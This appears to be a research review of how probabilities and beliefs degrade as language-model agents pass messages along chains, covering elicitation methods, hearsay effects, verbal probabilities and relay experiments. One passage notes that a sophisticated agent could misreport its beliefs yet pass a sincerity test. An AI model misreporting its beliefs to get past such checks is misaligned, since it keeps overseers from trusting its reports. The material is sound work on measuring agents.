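Texts can also move towards a common form because agents keep some kinds of content and drop others. Ghafouri and Ferrara grouped the 26 tracked items in their library article by type to see which types lasted. The story's basic elements, such as people, places and organisations, tended to persist. The vote count, survey percentages, quotations and hedges faded quickly. A reader at the end of the chain would therefore learn who was involved in the project but little about the evidence for and against it.

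The type of information is hard to separate from its position in the article. As in most news stories, the first sentence gives the city, the budget and the number of libraries. The survey results come near the end, in the same paragraph as one of the two hedges. A model that preserved the opening lines best would produce much the same pattern as one that preserved names better than percentages. Running the chain again with the paragraphs reordered would help to separate the two.

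Ghafouri and Ferrara ran further chains on texts with several viewpoints and on emotional texts. When arguments competed for space, strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones disappeared. Emotional language became milder, especially when it expressed morally charged negative feelings. The instruction to share "the important parts" may also partly explain the lost arguments, because an agent could reasonably decide that a weak argument isn't important. The milder emotion is harder to explain that way, and it fits the older models' tendency towards low toxicity.

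In one experiment, people read either the original texts or the versions that came out of 100 hops. Readers found the transmitted versions more credible and more polished, but they remembered fewer facts, saw less balance between viewpoints and felt less emotional impact. Asking readers to rate the quality of the last message would therefore be a bad way to check a chain, since the ratings could rise as information was lost.

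### Text scores and factual errors

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that text comparison is a useful early warning, because its scores may not always get worse when the answers become less accurate. They ran 500 short chains in which GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B answered questions from ten fields. A program split each of the 1,250 answers into individual claims and scored them for hallucination, meaning content that is false or unsupported.

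In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell by about a third, from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between suppressing hallucinations and preserving facts. Later agents may, for example, have removed some correct claims along with doubtful ones.

The hallucination score may also have changed for reasons unrelated to truth, because it relies partly on embeddings. One part of the score rewards each claim for high cosine similarity to the closest fact in a reference list. If the reference dose is 5 mg and the claimed dose is 50 mg, the similarity could still be high. The other part comes from a language-model judge, which is more likely to detect the wrong dose. But the formula gives the judge less weight when the claims closely resemble the reference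 facts, which is also when the embedding part could miss a single wrong word.

The scores also don't fall to zero for correct claims. The paper first defines a claim's score in another way, by turning its similarities with all the reference facts into probabilities and calculating the Jensen–Shannon divergence from a distribution that puts all the probability on the best match. Suppose a claim repeats one of ten reference facts exactly and has a similarity of 0.3 with each of the others. The formula gives the matching fact a probability of only 0.18, so the correct claim gets a hallucination score of 0.44 nats. A longer reference list would raise the score further. The final score also adds a penalty for resemblance to known patterns of hallucination, and this penalty never falls to zero. An average of 0.422 therefore doesn't mean that 42% of the claims were false.

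Each agent in these chains received the original question and all the earlier answers, and could add information from its training. A later agent could therefore correct an earlier one, which an agent in a strict relay usually can't do because it receives only the last message. The hallucination score fell under repeated revision with full access to the history, which is no reason to expect the same improvement from a strict relay.

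## Whether an agent's stated probability can be trusted as a measurement

None of the measures so far gives the probability an agent assigns to a claim, so none would show that the decider's estimated probability of a delay had moved from 60% to 75%. To find that out, an experimenter has to ask the decider for a probability, which is called elicitation. The answer might change with the question, and it need not match how the agent behaves.

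### Five ways to obtain a belief

The simplest way to measure an agent's belief is to ask it for a probability. This works with any model that returns text, but models overuse extreme values. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked two small models how likely various everyday statements were, and 30% of one model's answers and 42% of the other's were either 5% or lower or 95% or higher. If an agent already gives a delay a probability of 100%, its answer can't go any higher, so further evidence of the delay would seem to have no effect.

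Asking an agent for a phrase such as "likely" requires no more access to the model than asking for a number. However, the experimenter must then decide what number the phrase stands for, and the phrase may not change when the agent's estimate shifts from 70% to 75%.

Experimenters can also get token probabilities from some models. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one, so an experimenter can ask a yes-or-no question and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses this method for models that answer directly, rescaling the two figures to add up to 1, but relies on stated probabilities for models that reason first. Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities. Token probabilities can also mislead, because they measure how likely the model is to write each word next. A reasoning model may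 have already written its answer in its reasoning, so the final "Yes" could have a probability near 1 whatever doubts came earlier.

Sampling means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. It needs only text, but every answer requires another call, and at a temperature near zero nearly all the answers will be the same. The count may also reflect how the agent chooses its answer rather than how likely it thinks the event is. An agent that puts the chance of delay at 70% could sensibly answer "yes" every time it is asked whether the project will be late, giving a count of 100%. This problem may get worse as models improve. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that stronger models' decisions came closer to a fixed rule, under which the model always acts once its belief passes a certain level.

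Finally, an experimenter can infer an agent's belief from its choices. Suppose the agent is offered a bet that loses one point if the project is on time. If it accepts when a delay would win four points but declines when a delay would win only two, its probability of a delay should lie between 20% and 33%. This method also needs only text, but it takes several questions and an assumption about the agent's preferences. An agent that generally avoids bets would seem less confident of a delay than it is.

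### Different methods, different answers

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) applied four methods to the same conversations, in which a model answered a short factual question and the user then replied. The methods were the model's stated confidence, the average token probability of its answer, the probability it gave to "true" when asked about its own answer, and a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Tran had trained the probe to predict whether first answers were correct.

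With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, stated confidence fell when the user merely asked again, although accuracy hardly changed. On the same turns, the token probability often rose and the probability of "true" barely moved. The probe's reading rose both for answers that stayed wrong and for answers that became right, so it wasn't a measure of truth. This probe result did not hold up on new questions for four of the other five models. Depending on the method, an experimenter could have reported falling, rising or steady confidence in the same conversation.

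Methods of measuring confidence can also respond differently to the quality of evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with several kinds of supporting text, and measured confidence by stated numbers, token probabilities and sampling. Sound evidence raised confidence under all three. In some texts, the right answer came from luck, such as a guess or a vague memory. These texts slightly raised confidence as measured by token probabilities and sampling, but made no significant difference to stated confidence. Which result is better depends on whether confidence should forecast accuracy or reflect the quality of the reasoning. The texts contained the right answer and accuracy improved, so higher confidence was justified only as a forecast.

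Stated confidence was unreliable in other cases. When GPT-3.5 received misleading explanations for mathematics problems, its average stated confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. On science questions, an irrelevant passage lowered its confidence from 85% to 71%. If newer models do the same, an agent that pads its message with irrelevant detail could shift the next agent's belief without changing any relevant fact. Both models date from 2024, so this would need testing on newer ones.

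Researchers disagree about which method of measuring a model's confidence is best. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) compared four methods on Llama models with one to eight billion parameters and got the best results from token probabilities in a multiple-choice question that paired a claim with its opposite. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons of stated and token confidence conflicted, and finds that which does better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical.

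Most of these comparisons judge a method by whether confident answers tend to be correct. In a chain, the experimenter needs to know whether the agent's stated probability reflects what guides its behavior, even if the agent is wrong.

### Comparing what an agent reports with what it does

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a test of whether a roughly rational agent could sincerely hold the beliefs a model states and still act as the model does. A roughly rational agent tends to choose options it expects to turn out well, but with some randomness.

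Suppose the decider reports a 30% chance of delay for each of 200 projects, and pays for another month of the old system in half of them. If the projects it paid for turn out late more often than the others, the decider was using information that its 30% left out. A complete report of its belief would leave nothing more to learn about the outcome from its action. In the notation of the theory section, with $A$ for the action, $Y$ for the outcome and $P$ for the stated probability,

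$$I(A;Y\mid P)=0.$$

An agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would also satisfy this equation, so Yamin and colleagues add another condition. As the stated probability rises, the agent's choices must shift towards actions that are worth more if the event happens. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much the agent values each outcome, because a program searches for any set of values that would fit the choices. Yamin and colleagues prove that both conditions hold if and only if some roughly rational agent, with beliefs exactly matching the stated probabilities, would behave just as the model does.

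The test covered GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model received 200 cases from each of four medical tasks, such as detecting heart disease. It gave a probability in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To gauge the size of the failure, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability, then added the model's action to the prediction. This reduced the error by 15% on average for Llama, but by only 5–6% for the other models. Nine combinations clearly met the condition on choices and one clearly failed it. In the other six, the choices might not have responded to the stated probability across its whole range.

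Rounding could account for part of the failure. If an honest agent believes 27% in one case and 33% in another but reports 30% in both, it may still act differently in the two cases. Passing would be weak evidence of sincerity, because a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass, as Yamin and colleagues point out.

The test applies widely because it doesn't specify the agent's values, but this also means it can't show whether a bad decision came from a wrong belief or from acting badly on a correct one. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these causes by telling the model the penalty for each error and using tasks where the correct posterior is known.

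### How much one number captures

Smolin and Wilder compared a single stated probability with many other answers about the same case. They gave nine models 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 separate prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating on a five-point scale, and 13 asked for a decision, often specifying betting odds or how bad an error would be.

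They then fitted a statistical model that assumes one hidden belief per case, a number between 0 and 1 that influences all 16 answers. If a language model's answers to different prompts are inconsistent, no single number can predict them well. They scored the predictions by the share of pairs of cases put in the right order, where guessing gets 0.5. For the most capable models, the score ranged from about 0.8 to 0.95.

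For the best models, the stated probability alone retained over 90% of the other answers' predictive performance above chance. For example, if the other answers ordered 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ordered 87% correctly, where chance is 50%, the share would be 0.37 divided by 0.40, or about 93%. The share was much lower for weak models, whose answers were also less consistent with one another. This is a problem for relay experiments that use small models to make losses easier to see, because their stated probabilities are the least reliable as measurements.

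A high share does not mean that the stated probabilities are accurate. The score depends only on their order, so a model that reported every probability ten points too high could score just as well. That error would cancel in the difference between two hops, but not in a divergence such as KL.

The decision prompts also tested the choice-based method. Some posed the same decision in three ways: as a probability threshold, as a penalty for each type of error, and as a bet. The strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra, switched to acting close to the intended point in all three. Weaker models switched at different points, and often needed a stronger belief before they would bet. An experimenter who relied on bets would therefore have underestimated their beliefs.

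### Evidence that someone else reports

Each handover changes how an agent learns something. The intake agent reads that the supplier missed a delivery, while the decider reads another agent's statement that the supplier missed it. Jhang measured how much this kind of change in wording matters.

The items came from a dataset where people had written one sentence that makes a statement about a photograph more likely and another that makes it less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but much less so if a water-splashing festival is nearby. Jhang used 240 pairs of these sentences with two small models and 120 with the rest. Half the prompts introduced the new sentence with "Here is something else you learned" and half with "Someone said that". Every estimate came from a separate call, so no answer could influence another.

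The measure of movement is half the gap between the probability after the supporting sentence, $p_S$, and the probability after the opposing one, $p_W$:

$$s=\frac{p_S-p_W}{2}.$$

If a model gives 90% after one and 50% after the other, $s$ is 20 points. The estimate before either sentence cancels out.

Jhang also varied the form of the question, asking either for a single probability or for five estimates with a weight for each, and took the weighted average of the five. The table shows six of the 15 model configurations. "Extreme answers" are those of 5% or less, or 95% or more.

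| Model | Movement, "you learned" (points) | Reduction with "someone said" | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Reduction with five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 29.6% | 4.3% | 7.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 42.0% | 4.9% | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 14.4% | 4.2% | 2.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 25.2% | 14.4% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 24.0% | 17.5% | −0.5 |
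| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 32.3% | 23.3% | 3.7 |

Presenting the sentence as hearsay reduced movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. It removed about a fifth of the movement for GPT-6.1 Sol. The evidence for an effect was inconclusive for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B.

Besides weakening models' responses, hearsay produced more shifts in the wrong direction in the first seven configurations. The share rose from 16% to 22% for OLMo and from 9% to 12% for GPT-6.1 Sol. In a comparison that Jhang made after seeing the results, GPT-6.1 Sol discounted hearsay mainly when it counted against the statement, while OLMo did so almost only when it counted in favour. A relay could therefore push beliefs up or down overall even if it passed on favourable and unfavourable evidence equally well.

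Some discounting is reasonable, because the person quoted may be wrong. The dataset gives only the direction each sentence should move the estimate, so Jhang doesn't claim that the models moved too much or too little. But experimenters comparing hops should account for the effect. If one agent reads a fact directly and the next reads it as a colleague's claim, their beliefs may differ by several points even when the fact is intact. The effect could be quite different in size in a real chain, because "someone" is anonymous and an agent usually knows which agent sent a message. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o reported higher confidence when the evidence came from an authoritative source.

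Asking for five estimates made extreme answers less common in every configuration, but it also made the small models much less responsive to evidence. OLMo's estimates moved about two thirds less, so an experimenter might conclude that its belief had survived a handover intact when the question format had hidden a change. The reduction in movement was under four points for the larger models in the table, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no clear reduction.

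Single answers are also noisy. When Jhang repeated the single-estimate question, the answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. For Qwen3-8B, the noise is nearly five times the average effect of hearsay, so the effect can be seen only by averaging over many items.

### From a number to a word and back

Agents may also pass on probabilities in words. If the summariser turns a 30% chance of delay into "a delay is unlikely", the decider has to estimate the original number from the word "unlikely".

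Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number for each of 11 expressions of probability, ten times each, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people for the expressions in between. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. Some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%.

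The probabilities people give for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only about 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%. A person reading a message between agents may therefore take "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the next agent will.

Petridis and colleagues also had models put a random number into words, then used a separate call to turn the words back into a number. Most models did this fairly consistently, but a few did no better than chance. Asking for an explanation with the number made individual models more consistent but increased the differences between models. That could do more harm than good in a chain that mixes models, where the writer and reader must agree.

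These tests present the words on their own. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belém and colleagues, who asked models what probability a speaker had in mind when using such an expression. The models gave higher numbers when they considered the speaker's statement true. The decider's reading of "unlikely" may therefore depend on its existing beliefs about the supplier, and a fixed table for converting words into numbers would not account for this.

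### Asking a copy of the agent

Suppose an experimenter asks for the summariser's belief just before it writes its message, and it answers 75%. That figure is now part of the conversation, and the summariser may include it in the message or choose firmer wording to match. The decider would then receive a message that the measurement had changed.

The usual solution is to copy everything the agent has read and written, add the question to the copy, record the answer and delete the copy. The original agent never sees the question. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a game of twenty questions, where a model had to choose one of ten numbers or objects in secret and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers used a copy of the conversation to ask the model which one it had chosen.

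GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns when the choice was a number and on 23% when it was an object. Nearly every game with any of the models included at least one change, even though the experimenters had set the temperature to zero wherever the service allowed it. According to Luo and colleagues, the choices shifted unless the conversation stated them. The model probably never settled on an answer, so each question made it produce one that fitted the conversation so far. These results show that a clear answer from a copy doesn't guarantee that the agent held that view before the question. They don't show that probability estimates are equally unstable, because a secret choice isn't the same as a belief based on evidence.

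A good copy of an agent must include its reasoning as well as its messages. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If a commercial service hides the reasoning, or the experimenter leaves it out, the copy may give a different probability than the original agent would have.

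Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, provide the closest direct evidence that asking a question changes what it is meant to measure. They used probes to track four emotional states, such as interest and focus, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Asking a model to rate its state shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the reading at the same point after the user's normal next message. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. However, they didn't study stated probabilities, and they removed each question before the conversation continued, so they didn't test whether it affected later messages.

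Tran's results suggest that asking an agent for its confidence might change the confidence it states, since Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell after a repeated question. An experimenter who questioned an agent repeatedly inside a chain could mistake such a decline for drift. However, Tran didn't separate the effect of asking for a confidence figure from the effect of the user's other words, and no second agent read the answers.

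Yamin and colleagues asked about beliefs and actions in separate conversations because, in experiments with people, stating a belief can change what a person does next. They didn't test whether the same is true of language models. None of these studies compares a chain questioned directly with one questioned through copies. Such a test would need many runs of both kinds, plus runs with no questions, and would compare the messages that reach the last agent. Messages from the runs with no questions should match those from the chains questioned through copies, apart from ordinary variation between runs. If they didn't, the copying procedure itself would be changing the messages.

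## Experiments that follow probabilities from agent to agent

To follow a belief along a chain, an experimenter needs a probability from every agent. Ao and colleagues obtained these from token probabilities in the experiments accompanying their theorem on communication loss. They also measured the accuracy of the last agent's answers, which fell so sharply that we can't conclude much from the probabilities without first examining the messages closely.

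### A relay for multiple-choice questions

The test used 200 four-option questions from MMLU, which covers science, the humanities, social science and other subjects. A single agent saw the question and the options, reasoned step by step and chose a letter. In the three-agent relay, only the first agent saw the question and the options. It was told to write two or three paragraphs on what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge were relevant, without answering it. The second agent read those paragraphs and reasoned about the choices, and the third read the second agent's output and picked a letter. Relays of two and five agents worked similarly.

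Another three-agent relay, the "posterior" condition, passed probabilities instead of prose. The first agent gave a probability for each of the four options, and only these numbers went down the chain. The last agent picked the option with the highest probability. This relay ran on 50 questions, so the table also gives the prose relay's score on 50 questions.

| Workflow (gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model) | Questions | Correct answers |
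|---|---|---|
| One agent | 200 | 90.7% |
| Two agents, prose | 200 | 41.2% |
| Three agents, prose | 200 | 43.5% |
| Five agents, prose | 200 | 22.5% |
| Three agents, prose | 50 | 58.1% |
| Three agents, probabilities | 50 | 75.2% |

The reasoning model o4-mini did no better at relaying. It scored 89.9% alone and 37.0% in the three-agent prose relay.

### Whether the question reached the last agent

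Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the five-agent relay did no better than chance. In another experiment in the paper, Ao and colleagues asked the same model about 200 fictional entities. It scored 24.3% without a reference tool and 82.7% with one. The last agent in the relay apparently had no more useful information than the model had about the fictional entities without the tool.

The most likely explanation is that the relay dropped the question, the options or both. The first agent's prompt didn't ask it to repeat either. The agent might write that the question was about cell biology, and even suggest mitochondria, without recording that mitochondria was option C. The last agent would then receive the subject but still have to guess the letter.

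Every agent in the relay was the same model, so missing knowledge can't explain the drop in accuracy. If each had copied the question and options word for word, the last would presumably have scored about 90%. A rough estimate assumes that the last agent scored 90.7% when it could work out the question and options, and 25% otherwise. On that assumption, it could work them out in only 28% of three-agent runs and 25% of two-agent runs, which suggests that most of the loss occurred in the first message.

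The paper includes no transcripts, so this is an inference from the prompts and scores. An experimenter could test it by searching the first agent's messages for the four options, or by giving the last agent the original question as well as the message. If accuracy returned to 90%, the relay had lost information the last agent needed. If accuracy stayed low, the message was misleading the agent or the agent was reasoning badly. These causes can't be distinguished from the existing scores. The three-agent figure covers 5,138 runs, although 30 runs of each question would make 6,000. If the other runs failed because the last agent couldn't name a letter, counting them as wrong would lower accuracy from 43.5% to about 37%.

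The comparison between prose and probabilities has a similar problem, because it changed both the format of the message and whether the first agent could answer. The first agent had to withhold its answer in the prose relay but had to give one in the posterior relay, where the later agents only had to preserve it. The 17-point gap therefore doesn't show that numbers convey beliefs better than words do. A fairer test would let the first agent write "C is the most likely answer, at about 80%" in its prose.

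Zeng's strong relay, by contrast, lost almost nothing over six hops, and having each agent analyse the brief first made little difference. This is probably mainly because Zeng's agents still passed on the whole brief, while in the multiple-choice relay the analysis replaced the question.

### What the divergences add

Ao and colleagues obtained beliefs partway through by appending a question to each stage: "If you had to answer now, which letter would you choose?" They read the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 1. They did the same for the final answers of the relays and the single agent. They could do this only with gpt-4.1-mini, because o4-mini doesn't provide token probabilities.

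The study used only KL divergence to compare the single agent's distribution for each question with the distribution at the end of the relay. Questions with a larger divergence tended to have a larger fall in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.72 for three agents and 0.44 for five.

Much of that correlation is built into the calculation. When the single agent is nearly certain of one letter, the KL divergence is close to $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the relay gives the same letter. The single agent was right about 90% of the time, so $-\ln q$ is usually the relay's log loss on the correct answer. A relay with a high log loss on a question tends to get it wrong. The correlation may be weaker for five agents because their accuracy had fallen to about chance, leaving less variation between questions to explain.

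The paper doesn't report the average divergence for each relay length, so it doesn't show how distortion grows as the relay gets longer. Ao and colleagues describe calculating the divergence at each handoff, which could have shown where information was lost, but they don't publish the values. The first agent could see the question, so its distribution should have been about as good as the single agent's. A large divergence between the first and second agents would have been direct evidence that the question was lost in the first message.

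They also did not test other ways of eliciting or averaging beliefs. As in the two-hop example in the theory section, averaging beliefs before comparing them could hide much of the loss. Suppose the single agent puts 97% on the right letter and 1% on each of the other three, while the last agent in the relay is equally confident in a letter chosen at random in each run. Calculating the divergence for each run and then averaging gives 3.29 nats. Averaging the relay's distributions first puts 25% on each letter, which reduces the divergence to 1.22 nats. The paper describes each point on its graph as an average over runs, which could mean either calculation.

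### Tasks where the right probability is known

The tasks of Chu and Shen, unlike MMLU, have known probabilities, which let them look separately at three requirements for good communication:

- *Sufficiency* is whether the format can hold what the final forecast needs, even if the sender makes no mistakes.
- *Selection* is whether the sender includes the relevant evidence.
- *Utilisation* is whether the reader draws the right conclusion from the evidence it receives.

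One task extends the connector example from the theory section. One agent knows the connector type, capacity and operating temperature that a customer ordered, and another knows the same three attributes of the product that arrived. Each attribute has two possible values in both the order and the product, which gives 64 equally likely combinations. The product is compatible if its connector matches the order and its other two ratings are at least as high as the order requires.

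An agent whose order has the lower requirement on both ratings should report a 50% chance of compatibility, because any product meets both requirements and only the connector is in doubt. The probability falls to 25% with one high requirement and 12.5% with two. The agent reports the same probability whichever connector the customer ordered. The product agent's probability doesn't reveal the connector type either, so nobody can tell from the two reports whether the connectors match. The table gives the best possible performance with different information, calculated from the rules of the task.

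| What the final reader knows | Best expected log loss (nats) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rules of the task | 0.594 | 72% |
| The rules and both agents' probabilities | 0.444 | 72% |
| The rules and all the specifications | 0 | 100% |

The probabilities improve the forecast but don't help with a yes-or-no answer. Of the 64 combinations, 46 are incompatible, and no way of interpreting the two reports does better than always answering "incompatible".

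Chu and Shen used 60 of the combinations to test three open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. When a fixed formula combined the agents' probabilities, each model got 44 of the 60 right. When a program sent the specifications themselves, each got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported their own probabilities exactly, so their errors came from the insufficient format and not from poor probability estimates.

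The formula also didn't use all the information in the reports. Across all 64 combinations, its expected loss was about 0.50 nats, compared with 0.44 for the best use of the same two numbers. The formula assumes that the agents' pieces of evidence are independent once the true answer is known, and in this task they aren't.

A third arrangement tested how well agents chose which facts to send. The agents took turns sending facts within a 64-token limit, and the 27B model got 53 of 60 right. In all seven errors, the reader had not received a fact it needed, and the same model answered correctly when given complete facts. The experiment's instructions probably caused the omissions, because they advised the first speaker to send no more than two facts, although all three of its relevant facts would have fitted into its allowance. When each agent chose its facts independently, with a larger allowance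 and advice to send up to four, the 27B model got all 60 right.

Neither Qwen model showed a utilisation failure on this task, though the 27B model's errors with the 1,024-entry lookup table were utilisation failures.

The same categories help describe the multiple-choice relay. Prose was a sufficient format, because the first agent could have copied the question into its message. If it left out the options, that was a selection failure, which the prompt had encouraged. An engineer could fix it by changing the instructions, without changing the message format.

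### When agents share some of their evidence

Sending probabilities can work well if agents combine them correctly. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, three agents had to forecast whether a machine was faulty, with prior odds of one to one. All three saw the result of a shared inspection, and each also had a private sensor reading that was 70% reliable. The right way to combine their probabilities $P_1,\dots,P_n$ is

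$$\operatorname{logit}P=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{logit}P_i-(n-1)\operatorname{logit}P_S,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $P_S$ is the probability based on the shared evidence alone. The last term is there because all $n$ agents have counted the shared evidence, and it should count only once.

Suppose the inspection, which is 75% reliable, and all three sensors indicate a fault. Each agent should report 87.5%. Adding the log-odds of their three reports without the correction gives 99.7%, but the right answer is 97.4%. Over all possible readings at this reliability, leaving out the correction raised the Qwen models' expected log loss from 0.398 to 0.638 nats. Always answering 50% would have given 0.693, so double counting removed most of the benefit of using the evidence.

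The same error can occur in a chain. Suppose the intake agent reports a 75% chance of delay, and the summariser agrees after reading the same project report. A decider that treats this agreement as a second piece of evidence will become too confident. To correct for this, the decider needs to know which evidence the two agents had in common, and the percentages alone don't contain that information.

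### Probabilities instead of decisions

Many agents pass on only a decision, such as "yes" or "approve". *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can stop useful information from spreading even when every agent reasons perfectly.

In their example, two agents must answer a yes-or-no question from three hidden clues, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. Each clue is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Agent A knows $b_1$ and $b_3$, and agent B knows $b_2$. The probability that the answer is yes is

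$$p=0.5+0.20\,b_1+0.15\,b_1b_2+0.10\,b_1b_2b_3.$$

Agent B can't use $b_2$ without knowing $b_1$, because the effect of $b_2$ depends on $b_1$. If $b_1$ and $b_3$ are $+1$ and $b_2$ is $-1$, the right probability is 45% and the better answer is no.

| Round | Speaker | If agents send probabilities | If agents send decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | B | 55% | Yes |
| 3 | A | 45%, so no | Yes |

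Agent B can work out from A's 70% that $b_1$ is $+1$ and lower the figure to 55%. Agent A can then work out $b_2$ and reach the correct 45%. If the agents exchange only decisions, B says yes whatever the value of $b_2$, so A learns nothing from B's reply, and further rounds don't help. Across all possible clues, agents that exchange only decisions make the wrong final choice a quarter of the time.

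The proof depends on exact numbers. One set of weights in the paper halves the effect of each successive clue, so a fifth clue moves the probability by only 1.6 percentage points in either direction. This shift is smaller than the average difference Jhang found between repeated answers from the same model, so noise could hide the effect of the later clues.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues also gave pairs of agents a six-by-six grid maze to solve together. Each agent could see only half the cells, and the pair exchanged messages for four rounds to choose each move. Stated probabilities did no better than decisions with GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5.4-nano, and only slightly better with GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct each stated distribution, using that distribution, the previous message and the correct moves. This correction at least doubled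 every model's success after four rounds.

Some of that improvement came from the layout of the mazes. Every route ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. With GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the trained correction, though with GPT-5 the trained correction did slightly better after several rounds. The trained correction had also learned from solved mazes, so it added evidence that the agents didn't have. The experiment shows that corrected probabilities can help, but doesn't establish how much the models' own uncertainty contributed.

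### How doubt disappears at a handoff

An agent may also have doubts that never enter its message. Shi, Zhang and colleagues use the term *confidence laundering* for what happens when an uncertain choice becomes a clean query or tool call, which the next agent then trusts too much. They give an example with three possible search queries:

| Agent's state | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query sent |
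|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 95% | 3% | 2% | Query 1 |
| Nearly undecided | 36% | 34% | 30% | Query 1 |

They propose using the entropy of the agent's distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, to measure what disappears. The entropy is 0.23 nats for the confident agent and 1.10 for the undecided one, almost the maximum for three options.

This measure can exaggerate the danger. If the three queries are different wordings of the same search, an agent could be undecided between them and still be certain to find the right page, so the next agent would lose nothing by not knowing about the near-tie. The doubt matters only if it would change what the next agent believes or does, and the entropy of the choice doesn't measure that.

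In a small test with Qwen-1.5B, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and labelled the model uncertain if the answers varied widely in meaning. They then tried to predict the label from what a later agent might receive. The model's internal activations predicted it best, ahead of a score, a written description of the uncertainty or the answer alone. But the label measures only how much the answers vary, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would count as certain. Passing on activations also requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't give, and a receiving model that can use them.

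*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* describes a simpler approach, a system called MASCAL that trains agents to send a reliable number. Each agent ends with the high or low mark described earlier, but software converts the model's relative preference for the two marks into a probability. The next agent receives this number, so it can distinguish 51% from 99%.

Training rewards an agent for correct answers and penalises the squared difference between its stated probability and the result. This is meant to calibrate the agent, so that answers it marks 70% are right about 70% of the time. The receiving agent is trained on real messages from the first agent, with extra weight on the parts of the receiving agent's output that change most when the first agent's probability is hidden.

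In one arrangement, the first agent answered part of a question and the second agent used that answer to answer the rest. The researchers then changed only the number in the message in the trained system. In the other arrangement in the table, the second agent reviewed a complete answer to a math problem.

| Number that the second agent receives | Search questions, correct | Mathematics review, correct |
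|---|---|---|
| The first agent's own probability | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| None, marked as unavailable | 50.0% | 77.4% |
| A random probability | 49.3% | 73.1% |

Accuracy on the search questions fell by nine points when the first agent's confidence number was removed, so the second agent was using it. The second agent also searched more when that confidence was low. In mathematics, where the reviewer could check the working, removing the number made little difference, but replacing it with a random one clearly hurt performance. The nine-point fall doesn't measure how much an ordinary system would gain from adding confidence numbers, because this agent had learned to rely on them. A system trained without them scored 47.5% on the search questions, but its training also differed in other ways.

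The researchers also ran MASCAL on longer chains of three and four agents, after training it only on pairs. Accuracy was 37.9% on three-step questions and 20.2% on four-step questions, compared with 32.4% and 17.2% for the system without confidence. The paper describes the calibration as stable because the Brier score was 0.190 for the shorter chains and 0.174 for the longer ones. (This version looks only at the probability that the answer is right, so its values are half those of the two-outcome version used earlier.)

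However, a low score is easier to get when nearly every answer is wrong. A program that reported 20.2% for every four-step answer would score 0.161, better than MASCAL, though a constant forecast on the three-step questions would score 0.235, worse than MASCAL. The four-step probabilities still ranked right answers above wrong ones about 76% of the time, so they were informative, but their overall level was wrong.

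### Why step confidences can't be multiplied

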